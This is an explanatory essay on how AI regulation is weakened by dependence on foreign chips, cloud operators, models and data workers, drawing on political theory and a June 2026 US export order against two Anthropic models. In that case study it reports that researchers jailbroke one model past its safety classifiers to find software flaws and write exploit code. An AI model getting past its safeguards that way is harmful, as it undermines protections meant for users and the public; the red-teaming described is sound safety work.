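# AI rules that depend on workers and computing power from outside their jurisdiction

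## Rules, suppliers and the limits of jurisdiction

Governments have begun to make binding rules on how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must test a system before they sell it, what records they must keep and which uses of AI are illegal. A *regime* is a set of binding rules with someone to enforce them, whether made by one state, a group of states or a treaty. It binds only the people, companies and places over which its makers have *jurisdiction*, the legal authority to make, apply or enforce rules. (The word also means the territory where a state holds that authority.) AI systems draw on parts and labour from many countries, and almost no state has all of them within its jurisdiction. An *outside supplier* is a person, company or state that is not bound by a regime's rules but provides something the regime needs.

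A jurisdiction that relies on outside suppliers may have excellent rules and still lose control of the AI systems it regulates, because others can decide whether those systems keep running and who sees their data. The risk depends on which inputs come from abroad, how few companies supply them, and which governments those companies answer to.

### The inputs of an AI system

Most of the AI supply chain exists to produce *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes four steps: some companies design chips, others manufacture them, others install them and provide the compute, and AI developers use it. Making a model also takes human labour, and the finished model is an input for anyone who uses it.

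An *AI chip* is a processor built for the calculations that AI systems need, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Few companies design them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the American company Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. The other large designers are Google, Amazon and AMD, which are also American, and China's Huawei.

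Most of these companies do not make their own chips but send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, including phone and car chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Taiwan could not make an AI chip alone, because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the fast memory used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits.

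The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are large clusters of data centres, had AI chips. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment suited to training models. The others could run models trained elsewhere, and most of the world's countries had no cloud region with AI chips.

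Most users of AI rent the chips they use over a network from an *operator*, the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it. The operator may not own the building and may be from another country. Amazon held 26% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's total compute.

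Trained models come from almost as few places. Epoch AI's data for 2025 include 104 notable language models from the United States, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from the United Kingdom, according to a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. These counts overstate the smaller producers' role. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all training compute at the frontier. The European Union has written some of the strictest rules for very large models, though foreign companies train most of these models. How a model reaches its users also matters. A developer can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The developer can withdraw access to its servers at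 any time but cannot recall copies of published weights.

The last input is *data work*, the human labelling, rating, transcription and moderation used to build and run AI systems. Workers might mark a tumour on a scan or judge which of two answers is better. They need only a computer, an internet connection and sometimes specialist training. Developers often buy the work through an *outsourcing company*, which employs or contracts the workers. A good deal of it is done in each of Kenya, India and the Philippines. National shares are harder to establish than for chips, because contracts pass through intermediaries and one platform can recruit in many countries at once.

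### Claiming authority and enforcing it

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the grounds on which a state can claim authority over data centres, following the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an American summary of the field. The most common is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil. The same principle covers effects, meaning conduct elsewhere that has substantial consequences inside the country, which is how a regulator can set conditions for a foreign company that sells to its citizens. Another ground, nationality, lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act.

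A *jurisdictional hook* is a link, such as a company's nationality or its sales in a market, that lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad. One data centre can have several. If it stands in one country, belongs to an operator from another and holds the records of people in a third, all three governments have a claim to regulate part of what happens there. Such overlaps are not rare, since American companies run close to half, by value, of the data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues found outside the United States.

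A government that claims jurisdiction may still be unable to enforce it. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether it can compel access to data or restrict the use of compute depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. International law also treats applying a law to events abroad differently from enforcing it there. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, left states considerable freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. Domestic law may therefore entitle an inspector to see a server in another country without giving the inspector a right to enter the building where it is kept.

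The regulator can put pressure on whatever is within its reach, such as a supplier's local office, bank account or permission to sell. Lehdonvirta and colleagues name three positions from which a state can impose rules on AI: authority over the developers, as the United States has; authority over a market that developers want, as the European Union has; or compute on its own territory. A state's leverage from its market depends on how much that market is worth to suppliers, so a supplier might leave a country of five million people rather than comply with a European law that the country had copied word for word.

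The political scientist Stephen Krasner called this practical side of authority "interdependence sovereignty", meaning the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies the term to flows of data. A state can have very little of this ability even when nobody disputes its right to govern. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* goes further, arguing that unless a state has some fallback capacity of its own, whoever controls the compute or the models can disregard its rules precisely when they matter most. That seems too strong for ordinary times, because companies obey foreign rules every day to keep their customers. It fits better when a supplier's own government has given it a conflicting order, since losing customers is unlikely to outweigh that.

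### Dependence and leakage

*Dependence* is the need for an input combined with the cost and time of replacing its supplier. Market shares are a poor guide to it. A hospital group that rents from Amazon could move to Microsoft or Google over some months and at some expense, so its dependence on Amazon is moderate. But moving would not protect it from an order from Washington, because all three companies are American. Measures of dependence therefore need to count suppliers separately from the governments behind them.

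How quickly a cutoff takes effect matters as much as its cost. Installed chips keep working after shipments stop. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, so a country that could buy no new chips would fall behind over years. If its services ran on a model hosted abroad, it could lose them within hours.

States often choose to depend on foreign suppliers, and the choice is sometimes sensible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that states may seek control over some components of AI while relying on foreign providers for others, and that for countries behind the frontier, the gains from adopting AI quickly can outweigh the wish for control. A hospital that waited ten years for a domestic model would have to treat its patients without one during that time.

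When rules reduce an activity where they apply, *leakage* is the share of that reduction offset by resulting growth elsewhere. Suppose new testing rules cut the compute used to train medical models in a country from 100 units a year to 40, and 45 of the missing 60 units move across the border. Leakage is 45 divided by 60, or 75%, and the rules have reduced the two countries' combined use by only 15 units. Calculating leakage always requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rules, because training that would have grown across the border anyway doesn't count. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to predict high leakage.

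### Four ways dependence can weaken a regime

Suppose a country has a strict AI law. Its hospitals use a model that flags urgent chest scans, and the law requires tests on local patients, a log of every result, a doctor's review and confidentiality for the scans. The developer and the operator that runs the model both come from a second country. The operator's data centre is in a third, where electricity is cheap, and the radiographers who marked the training scans live in a fourth. The hospitals' regulator can act because the hospitals are on its territory and the developer sells into its market. It can fine a hospital or ban the product, but it cannot inspect the servers unless the host country agrees.

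The developer's government may decide that the model is too sensitive for foreigners and order the company to cut off their access. The hospitals' law would then remain in force but have no model to apply to. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July.

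If a foreign order cut off the model, the harm to the hospitals would depend on whether they had kept enough radiologists to read the scans without it. This also limits their own regulator. Its heaviest penalty for a developer that breaks the rules is to ban the model, which would do the hospitals the same harm as the foreign order. The regulator will therefore hesitate to impose a ban, and the developer knows this.

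Foreign law can also affect the service while it is running normally. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to meet government requests for data wherever it is stored. A court in the developer's country could order the operator's head office to produce the scans, and the operator would then have to break either that order or the hospitals' confidentiality rule. The hospitals might never find out. Moving the data centre to the hospitals' country would remove the host country's power over the building, but the operator would still be subject to the laws of its own country. Export controls, which require a licence before listed goods or technology go to certain places or people, can also apply to the American chips in the data centre.

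Regulated activity can move abroad. For example, a local start-up that has been training a rival scan-reader at home, under the strict law, might rent compute in the host country instead. The law still applies to the finished model when a hospital buys it, so patients lose less than the 75% in the earlier sum suggests. But the company escapes the law's training-stage requirements on how it handles patient records, who can copy the weights and what tests it runs before selling to buyers in other countries. This leakage therefore threatens rules about making models more than rules about using them. The remedy is for the host country to adopt similar rules, but it may not want to. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, warned that newer entrants to AI may be reluctant to join a regime that would restrict their own industries.

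Finally, harm can fall on people the rules do not protect. The radiographers in the fourth country may work at night for a few cents an image, with no sick pay and no one to complain to. The law where the hospitals operate covers patients and perhaps doctors, but not these workers. The model passes every test, the logs are complete, and the regulator has no record of a problem. The workers depend on the developer more than it depends on them. It can move its labelling to another country within weeks, which is a large part of why they have so little bargaining power.

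It is fair to say that a narrow safety law, such as one on medical software, has not failed if it leaves foreign radiographers unprotected, because protecting them was never its purpose. That defence is harder to accept for a regime whose stated aim is to protect human dignity or fundamental rights. Working conditions also matter for the narrow law's own aim of safety, since tired people on piece rates miss tumours and the model learns from their mistakes.

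## How political theory explains a supplier's power

Political writers' first worries about relying on outsiders were about soldiers. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, the former Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli argued that a state cannot have good laws unless it is well armed, and so he considered whose soldiers a ruler should use. He thought mercenaries were useless because a small wage is not reason enough to die for an employer. He also distrusted their captains, since skilled ones would sooner or later pursue their own greatness at the employer's expense and unskilled ones would lose the war.

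Machiavelli feared auxiliaries, troops on loan from another ruler, even more than mercenaries. They arrive united and already obey someone else, so, as he wrote in *The Prince*, "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive". A Byzantine emperor once brought ten thousand Turkish soldiers into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they would not leave when the war was over.

A foreign cloud provider is partly like a mercenary and partly like an auxiliary, a soldier lent by another ruler. It serves whoever pays and may leave when the work stops paying. Its own government can also give it orders, so Machiavelli's fear of able auxiliaries applies to it too. The better a foreign model is at reading scans, the more a health service will build its work around it, and the more the service stands to lose if access ends. Machiavelli saw a similar dependence in France, where Louis XI had disbanded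 the infantry and hired Swiss soldiers instead. The French cavalry grew so used to fighting beside the Swiss that it could no longer win without them.

Machiavelli's two chapters are weak evidence because he explained away every example of loyal mercenaries. Florence and Venice had expanded with hired captains who never seized power. He attributed this to luck in Florence's case, and said that Venice had little to fear from its captains at first because it held little territory and had a great reputation. The English captain John Hawkwood never betrayed Florence, but Machiavelli said nobody could know whether Hawkwood would have stayed loyal had he won outright. This reasoning cannot show how often suppliers turn on their customers. Machiavelli's remedy was an army of one's own subjects. The equivalent for AI chips, a domestic supply, is out of reach for most countries, though he did allow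 that a mixed force was much better than a wholly foreign one.

### Stakes and alternatives

*The Prince* offers no way to measure how much power a given supplier holds. The sociologist Emerson (1962) later proposed a rule for this in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He criticised researchers for treating power as a personal trait, when the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, and that one side has it because of what the other side needs.

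In Emerson's theory, A's dependence on B rises with A's stake in what B provides. It falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, allowing for what A would have to give up to get it there. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, which Emerson wrote as Pba = Dab, where P is power and D is dependence. Likewise, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. Emerson did not claim to know exactly how stake and alternatives combine, which he thought was a matter for observation.

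The stronger side's advantage is the difference between the two sides' power over each other. Suppose, on a scale of 0 to 10, that a small country's health service depends on an American developer at 8, while the developer, which earns little there, depends on the health service at 1. The developer's advantage is 7. Nvidia and TSMC might each depend on the other at 9, since Nvidia has almost nowhere else to get its best chips made and TSMC would lose one of its largest customers without Nvidia. Neither has an advantage, but Emerson insisted that equal powers do not cancel out, so each company can still get the other to do a great deal.

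Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one side could overcome in the other. It can go unnoticed for years, because it shows only when the stronger side demands something the weaker side does not want to give. The demand does not have to concern the thing that created the dependence. For example, a government whose companies host another country's health records could use that position in a dispute over a digital tax.

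Each side's dependence has two parts, its stake in what the other provides and its alternatives to the other, so Emerson deduced exactly four ways to even out a lopsided relationship. The weaker side can lower its own stake, as a hospital does by keeping enough radiologists to work without the model. It can find another source, perhaps by running a model with published weights on its own chips. It can raise the stronger side's stake by offering something the supplier wants, such as a larger market. Or it can take away the stronger side's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with others in its position. A developer that loses one small country as a customer will sell to the next, but it cannot do that if twenty countries set the same condition. Similarly, a developer can easily replace the people who label its data as long as workers in other cities will accept less.

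Emerson called a fifth response cost reduction and treated it separately because it doesn't change the balance of power. The weaker side changes its values so that giving in is less painful. Emerson's example, which reflects its time, is a strictly raised girl who wants to date and talks herself out of her scruples when a boy makes advances. His demand no longer troubles her, but she is just as vulnerable to the next one. A government does the same when it drops a testing rule that a supplier dislikes and then decides that the rule was never very useful.

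### Trade as a source of influence

The economist Albert Hirschman had made a similar argument about states. His 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* explained how ordinary trade had helped Germany gain power over its smaller trading partners in south-eastern Europe. He distinguished two effects of trade on power. The *supply effect* is the strength a country gains from the goods themselves, above all in war. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees this effect today in countries that shift trade towards friendly partners, build up their own semiconductor industries and stockpile rare earths.

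The *influence effect* comes from a government's ability to stop trade with a partner country. Hirschman thought it depended on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade ended, and how strong a lobby the trade has created inside the partner country. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have wrecked the Bulgarian economy but barely affected Germany's, so Bulgarian exporters had a strong reason to press their own government to keep Germany content. A hospital manager who has reorganised a department around a foreign AI model has a similar reason to oppose a regulator's proposal to ban it.

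Hirschman did not think that this required a plot. German policy towards the region took shape before Hitler came to power, because Germany and some of its neighbours were short of strong currency. Harmless trade between large and small countries could create power for a later government to use. Hirschman therefore wanted to limit governments' right to control their own commerce, which differs from asking weak countries to trade less. The study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreigners they do not directly control is now called geoeconomics. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025), a teaching note for business students, links the field to Hirschman's book.

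Hirschman also devised an index of how far a country's trade is concentrated on a few partners. It is the square root of the sum of the squared percentage shares, and it reaches 100 when there is only one partner. Competition authorities use the same sum without the square root, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If a country buys its cloud services from three companies with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the squares are 3,600, 900 and 100. They add up to 4,600, so Hirschman's index is about 68.

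That figure is a fair summary if the companies answer to three different governments. If one government can command all three, the country in effect has a single supplier, and the index is 100. If that government can command only the two larger companies, the sum is 90 squared plus 10 squared, or 8,200, and the index is about 91.

Counting by government is closer to Hirschman's practice, since his trading partners were countries, and it makes the cloud market look much more concentrated. The worldwide cloud shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (26%, 19% and 16%) give an index of about 36 if the three count as separate suppliers, and 61 if they count as one because all three are under American law. (Including smaller providers would raise both figures somewhat.) Neither figure measures how hard a supplier is to replace, which was the second of Hirschman's influences. For example, a company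 with a 10% share may be the only seller of a part that everything else needs to work.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called a country *sensitive* if events abroad harm it before it has had time to change its policies, and *vulnerable* if the harm continues after it has changed them. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is very vulnerable.

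The distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability works well for classifying AI inputs. A hospital that uses a model hosted abroad is highly sensitive, but it may not be very vulnerable if it can install a comparable model with published weights within a few weeks. If a country can't buy any more chips, it is barely sensitive at first, but it is very vulnerable if it can't find a replacement even after years of trying. A plan that protects against one of these dangers may not protect against the other. Stockpiled chips, for example, don't help on the day a foreign developer closes its service unless someone has already installed a usable model on them.

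### Hubs

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly considered pairs of countries that trade with each other. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can therefore affect people in countries it trades little with.

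Farrell and Newman described two ways a state can use a hub. It can exclude someone from the hub, which they called the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through it, the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. In the AI supply chain, the chokepoint effect corresponds to *cutoff power*, a government's power to make its companies stop supplying a service, chip or model. The panopticon effect corresponds to *disclosure power*, a government's power to make its companies hand over data, including data held abroad.

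Their main example was SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange cross-border payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran had little trade with the United States, so an index of Iranian trade would not have shown how much power Washington had over it.

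Besides having a hub in its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company that runs the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that a state without them may have a hub and gain little from it. This helps explain why the same American cloud companies could look harmless for a decade and alarming afterwards, because their place in the network had changed less than the US government's readiness to issue orders. Using a hub also has a drawback for the state that controls it, since every exclusion gives other governments a reason to build a way around it.

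### Whether a lopsided trade is already priced in

All of these accounts assume that a state which needs the trade less can get its way with one that needs it more. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) used bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence by itself gives no political influence, because the terms of trade already reflect that inequality.

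Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 100 to a country's hospitals and costs the supplier 20 to provide, leaving a gain of 80 to divide. If the hospitals have no alternative, an even split puts the price at 60 and leaves each side 40 better off. If they had a local alternative that would leave them 30 better off, only 50 would remain to bargain over, and an even split of that would put the price at 45. Depending on the supplier therefore raises the price the hospitals pay by 15.

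Now the supplier's government asks the country to drop a testing rule, and threatens to end the service if it refuses. The rule is worth 15 to the country, and its removal is worth only 5 to the supplier's side. The country can refuse for the same reason it did not have to pay 75 for the service. Dropping the rule at a price of 60 would leave it 25 better off than having no service, and so would paying 75 and keeping the rule. The supplier could not get 75 because both sides knew that it would also lose 40 if the service ended. To get the rule dropped, it would have to cut its price by at least 15 in return for something worth 5 to it, so it will not make that trade.

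A deal is possible only when the side receiving a concession gains more from it than the other side loses by making it. If dropping the rule meant a loss of 5 for the country and a gain of 15 for the supplier, a price cut of 10 would leave each of them 5 better off. Wagner argued that whether such a deal exists has nothing to do with which side is more dependent, or by how much. A large state that already sets its tariffs at the most profitable level therefore has no trade leverage left to use for political ends. Wagner did not expect the result to change in a world of many states, where the weaker side can look for other partners.

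The argument is strongest against loose claims about leverage, and it correctly holds that a threat to end a profitable trade is expensive for the side that makes it. But several of its conditions fail for AI services. Wagner's model assumes two bargainers who know everything relevant about each other, which Wagner admitted is a simplification. Wagner also conceded in the same article that when supplies are interrupted and officials have to ration what remains, a foreign supplier's bargaining power may exceed its power in the market. Access to a scan-reading model after a cutoff would be such a case.

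Another difficulty is that the company sets the price, but the government can order the service cut off. Amazon competes with Microsoft and Google, so the price of cloud services reflects the cost of switching from one American company to another rather than the harm of losing all three at once, which only Washington can bring about. In the figures above, the hospitals pay 45 because they have an alternative, but the government that can remove that alternative has received nothing for leaving it in place. The government's gains and losses also differ from the company's. If the service ends, the company loses 25, which officials who care mainly about security may barely count.

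Officials who restrict access may not be trying to bargain. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to two models without offering to restore it in exchange for a concession. The restriction would have been a poor bargaining move, but buyers lost the service anyway. Wagner's article mentions a related finding from the literature on sanctions, that governments can have good reasons to impose them even when they do little to change the target's policy.

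Hirschman himself had doubts by then. In *Beyond asymmetry*, a 1978 essay on his earlier book, he suggested that a weaker country can make up for its lack of means by wanting the outcome more. The dominant power has many partners and other concerns, so it pays less attention to the relationship than the dependent country does. That may help a small state in a negotiation that lasts for years, but it is less useful when an order takes effect the same afternoon.

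### Power that nobody uses

Wagner asked whether a government can extract anything from a country that depends on it. Republican theorists, named after the Roman idea of a free citizen and not the American party, think the dependent country has lost something even if the government never tries. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free only when nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. Slaves with a kind master may go for years without an order, but they are still unfree because the master could give one at any time. Employees are freer to the extent that labour law, unions and the chance to resign limit what an employer can do to them.

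Pettit applied this idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), arguing that a people should be free from domination by other states, multinational companies and international bodies. The ideal covers peoples whose own state represents them, since protecting a tyrant from foreign pressure does not free the tyrant's subjects. On this view, a state with excellent AI laws is dominated if a foreign government could switch off the systems those laws govern whenever it liked, even if relations are friendly and it has never done so.

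Power of this sort is easy to see when a single owner holds it. Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025) begins with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk dismissed about half of the staff, restored accounts that the company had banned and briefly suspended some journalists. He also polled users on whether he should step down as head of the company and promised to abide by the result. He lost the vote and handed over the post some months later. Hoeksema argues that Musk might use the platform well, and might even consult its users, but does not have to. Musk followed the poll's result by choice, and he remained the owner after he stepped down.

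The rival view is that a supplier does no wrong if it behaves well, so there is little reason to complain about things it has not done. The best argument for this view is that customers often think the bargain is good. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, holds that control over a technology is legitimate if the people it affects consent to it, either by having a say in decisions or because the results serve their needs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google offered health authorities a way to build contact-tracing apps, on the condition that infection data would not go into a central database. Britain and Germany accepted because they were struggling to make an app work without the companies' help. France thought the terms were too restrictive for its health policy and built its own app.

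Roberts does not conclude that good results settle the matter. He calls the largest technology companies only "quasi-sovereigns" because he finds that they give the public little say over AI and that their record of serving public needs is open to question. The contact-tracing case also favors the companies more than most cases do, because France could refuse, which limited their power over it. A health service that has spent five years fitting its work around one foreign model cannot refuse as easily, and its consent when it signed the contract is weak evidence of its position now. Good results are evidence of a supplier's past conduct, but they give no assurance about orders that its government may issue later.

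Republican theories of domination face the objection that, if the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, everyone is dominated and the term doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Nearly every state could be invaded by a stronger neighbour, and nearly every customer could lose a supplier. Republican theorists usually reply that domination comes in degrees and depends on what controls the power. A foreign government that must give notice, state its reasons and defend them before a tribunal that the buyer can use has less uncontrolled power than one that can act overnight by letter.

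Checks on power within the supplier's country do not fully protect customers abroad. An American export order may rest on a statute passed by an elected Congress, and American courts may review it, so to an American it may be a controlled use of power. A patient in Nairobi or Lisbon has no vote in those elections and little chance of a hearing in those courts, so the same order looks very different from there, even if nobody in Washington has behaved badly. The two views partly concern different questions, namely whether the supplier has done anything blameworthy and whether the customer is secure. The second question matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on a fallback.

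Some republicans go further and say that domination doesn't require a particular master. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that workers who own nothing can leave any given employer but must still work for one of them, and are dominated by the arrangement as a whole. Cloud customers are in a similar position when they can move from Amazon to Microsoft but not to a provider outside American jurisdiction. Crum and Rone, in *Unravelling Structural Domination in Cloud Computing*, apply this thinking to American providers in the European Union. They distinguish agential, structural and infrastructural domination, and ask how much of each is inherent in cloud computing and how much results from who owns the companies. Some loss of control seems hard to avoid, because customers who hand over their data need the provider to access it.

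Crum and Rone consider six alternatives: a cloud based in the EU, one without monopolies, one in public ownership, stronger rights for people over their data, a federation of linked providers, and doing without the cloud. They suggest combining measures, though governments could also use each one alone. Combining them seems sensible, because the options address different sources of power. An EU-based cloud would remove Washington's power to cut off the service but could leave a hospital just as dependent on one company. Breaking up a monopoly would help the hospital bargain but would not protect it from US government orders if all the successor companies were American. A publicly owned cloud would answer to voters, but it would also give control of the servers to the government that writes the rules, and citizens might want some protection from that.

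## Foreign governments that cut off services or demand data

Customers notice immediately when a government cuts off a service, but they may never learn that a government has obtained their records. Governments also use different laws to cut off services than to demand data. Most documented cases of both are American, because American companies sell most of the world's cloud services and many of its best models.

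### How a cutoff works

In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) identifies two bodies of law that let the American government cut off services. Sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let the Treasury block a named person or organisation, after which American companies may not do business with them. Export controls, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, let the Commerce Department bar the supply of American technology to particular destinations, uses or types of user, including people of a given nationality.

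The US Treasury can impose sanctions by adding a name to a public list, without contacting the cloud provider. American companies have to check their customers against the list and stop serving anyone on it. A target can ask the Treasury to remove its name or sue in an American court, but either takes far longer than it takes a provider to close an account.

An export order can be more private. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company an "is informed" letter that bars it from supplying a product without a licence. BIS can do this without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The company's customers do not receive the letter, so they learn of it from the company or when the service stops. Their contracts give them little protection, because a company cannot promise something its own government forbids.

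A threat to cut off services may be enough to change what a foreign company does. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer, which would have cut off its access to dollars. MBaer was already in trouble and was appealing against a Swiss order that revoked its licence. The day after the proposal, it dropped the appeal and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

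### The International Criminal Court's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and other atrocities. The United States is not a member, and it sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court used Microsoft for its email, and Khan reportedly lost access to his account after the sanctions.

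Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the International Criminal Court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. The company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If that reporting is right, a sanction on one official threatened the whole court's email, and the court had to carry out the cutoff itself. Chavez concludes only that, however it happened, one American sanction put the court's access to its own email at risk.

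People who work with the court have trouble challenging the sanctions. In *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US government argued that the plaintiffs in one lawsuit had no right to sue, because the courts require an "objectively reasonable" fear of prosecution. If judges accept that argument, someone who stops helping the court out of caution may be unable to challenge the sanctions.

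### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with added protections, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

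In a letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A *foreign person* is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and an Indian engineer on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

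The rule for foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An online service can guess which country a user is in from the network address, but not the user's nationality. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, a French student in Boston would still have had access, in breach of the order. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

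Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the use of a cyber weapon, and the export order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

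Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. When it later tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence denied it little. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

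Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had produced, while officials could reasonably care more about what a better jailbreak might produce. Fable 5 had the Mythos model behind its filters, and Anthropic itself thought that no provider could make a model fully jailbreak-proof. That concern would support a general rule on such models, but the Commerce Department acted overnight against one developer.

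Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government had put it on a national security blacklist, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order weakened that suspicion but didn't rule it out, because OpenAI limited the release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

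Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told members that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as export licences do. Four House members from both parties had already written to Lutnick about the process. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had complied with a statute that requires interagency review and public notice before it controls an emerging technology. It also asked whether models from other developers had the same capability.

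### Partial exemptions and the end of the order

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by exempting Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 American institutions were on the list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A British engineer could therefore use the model again at a listed American company but not at a British ministry. Fable 5, which far more people had been using, stayed under the order. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

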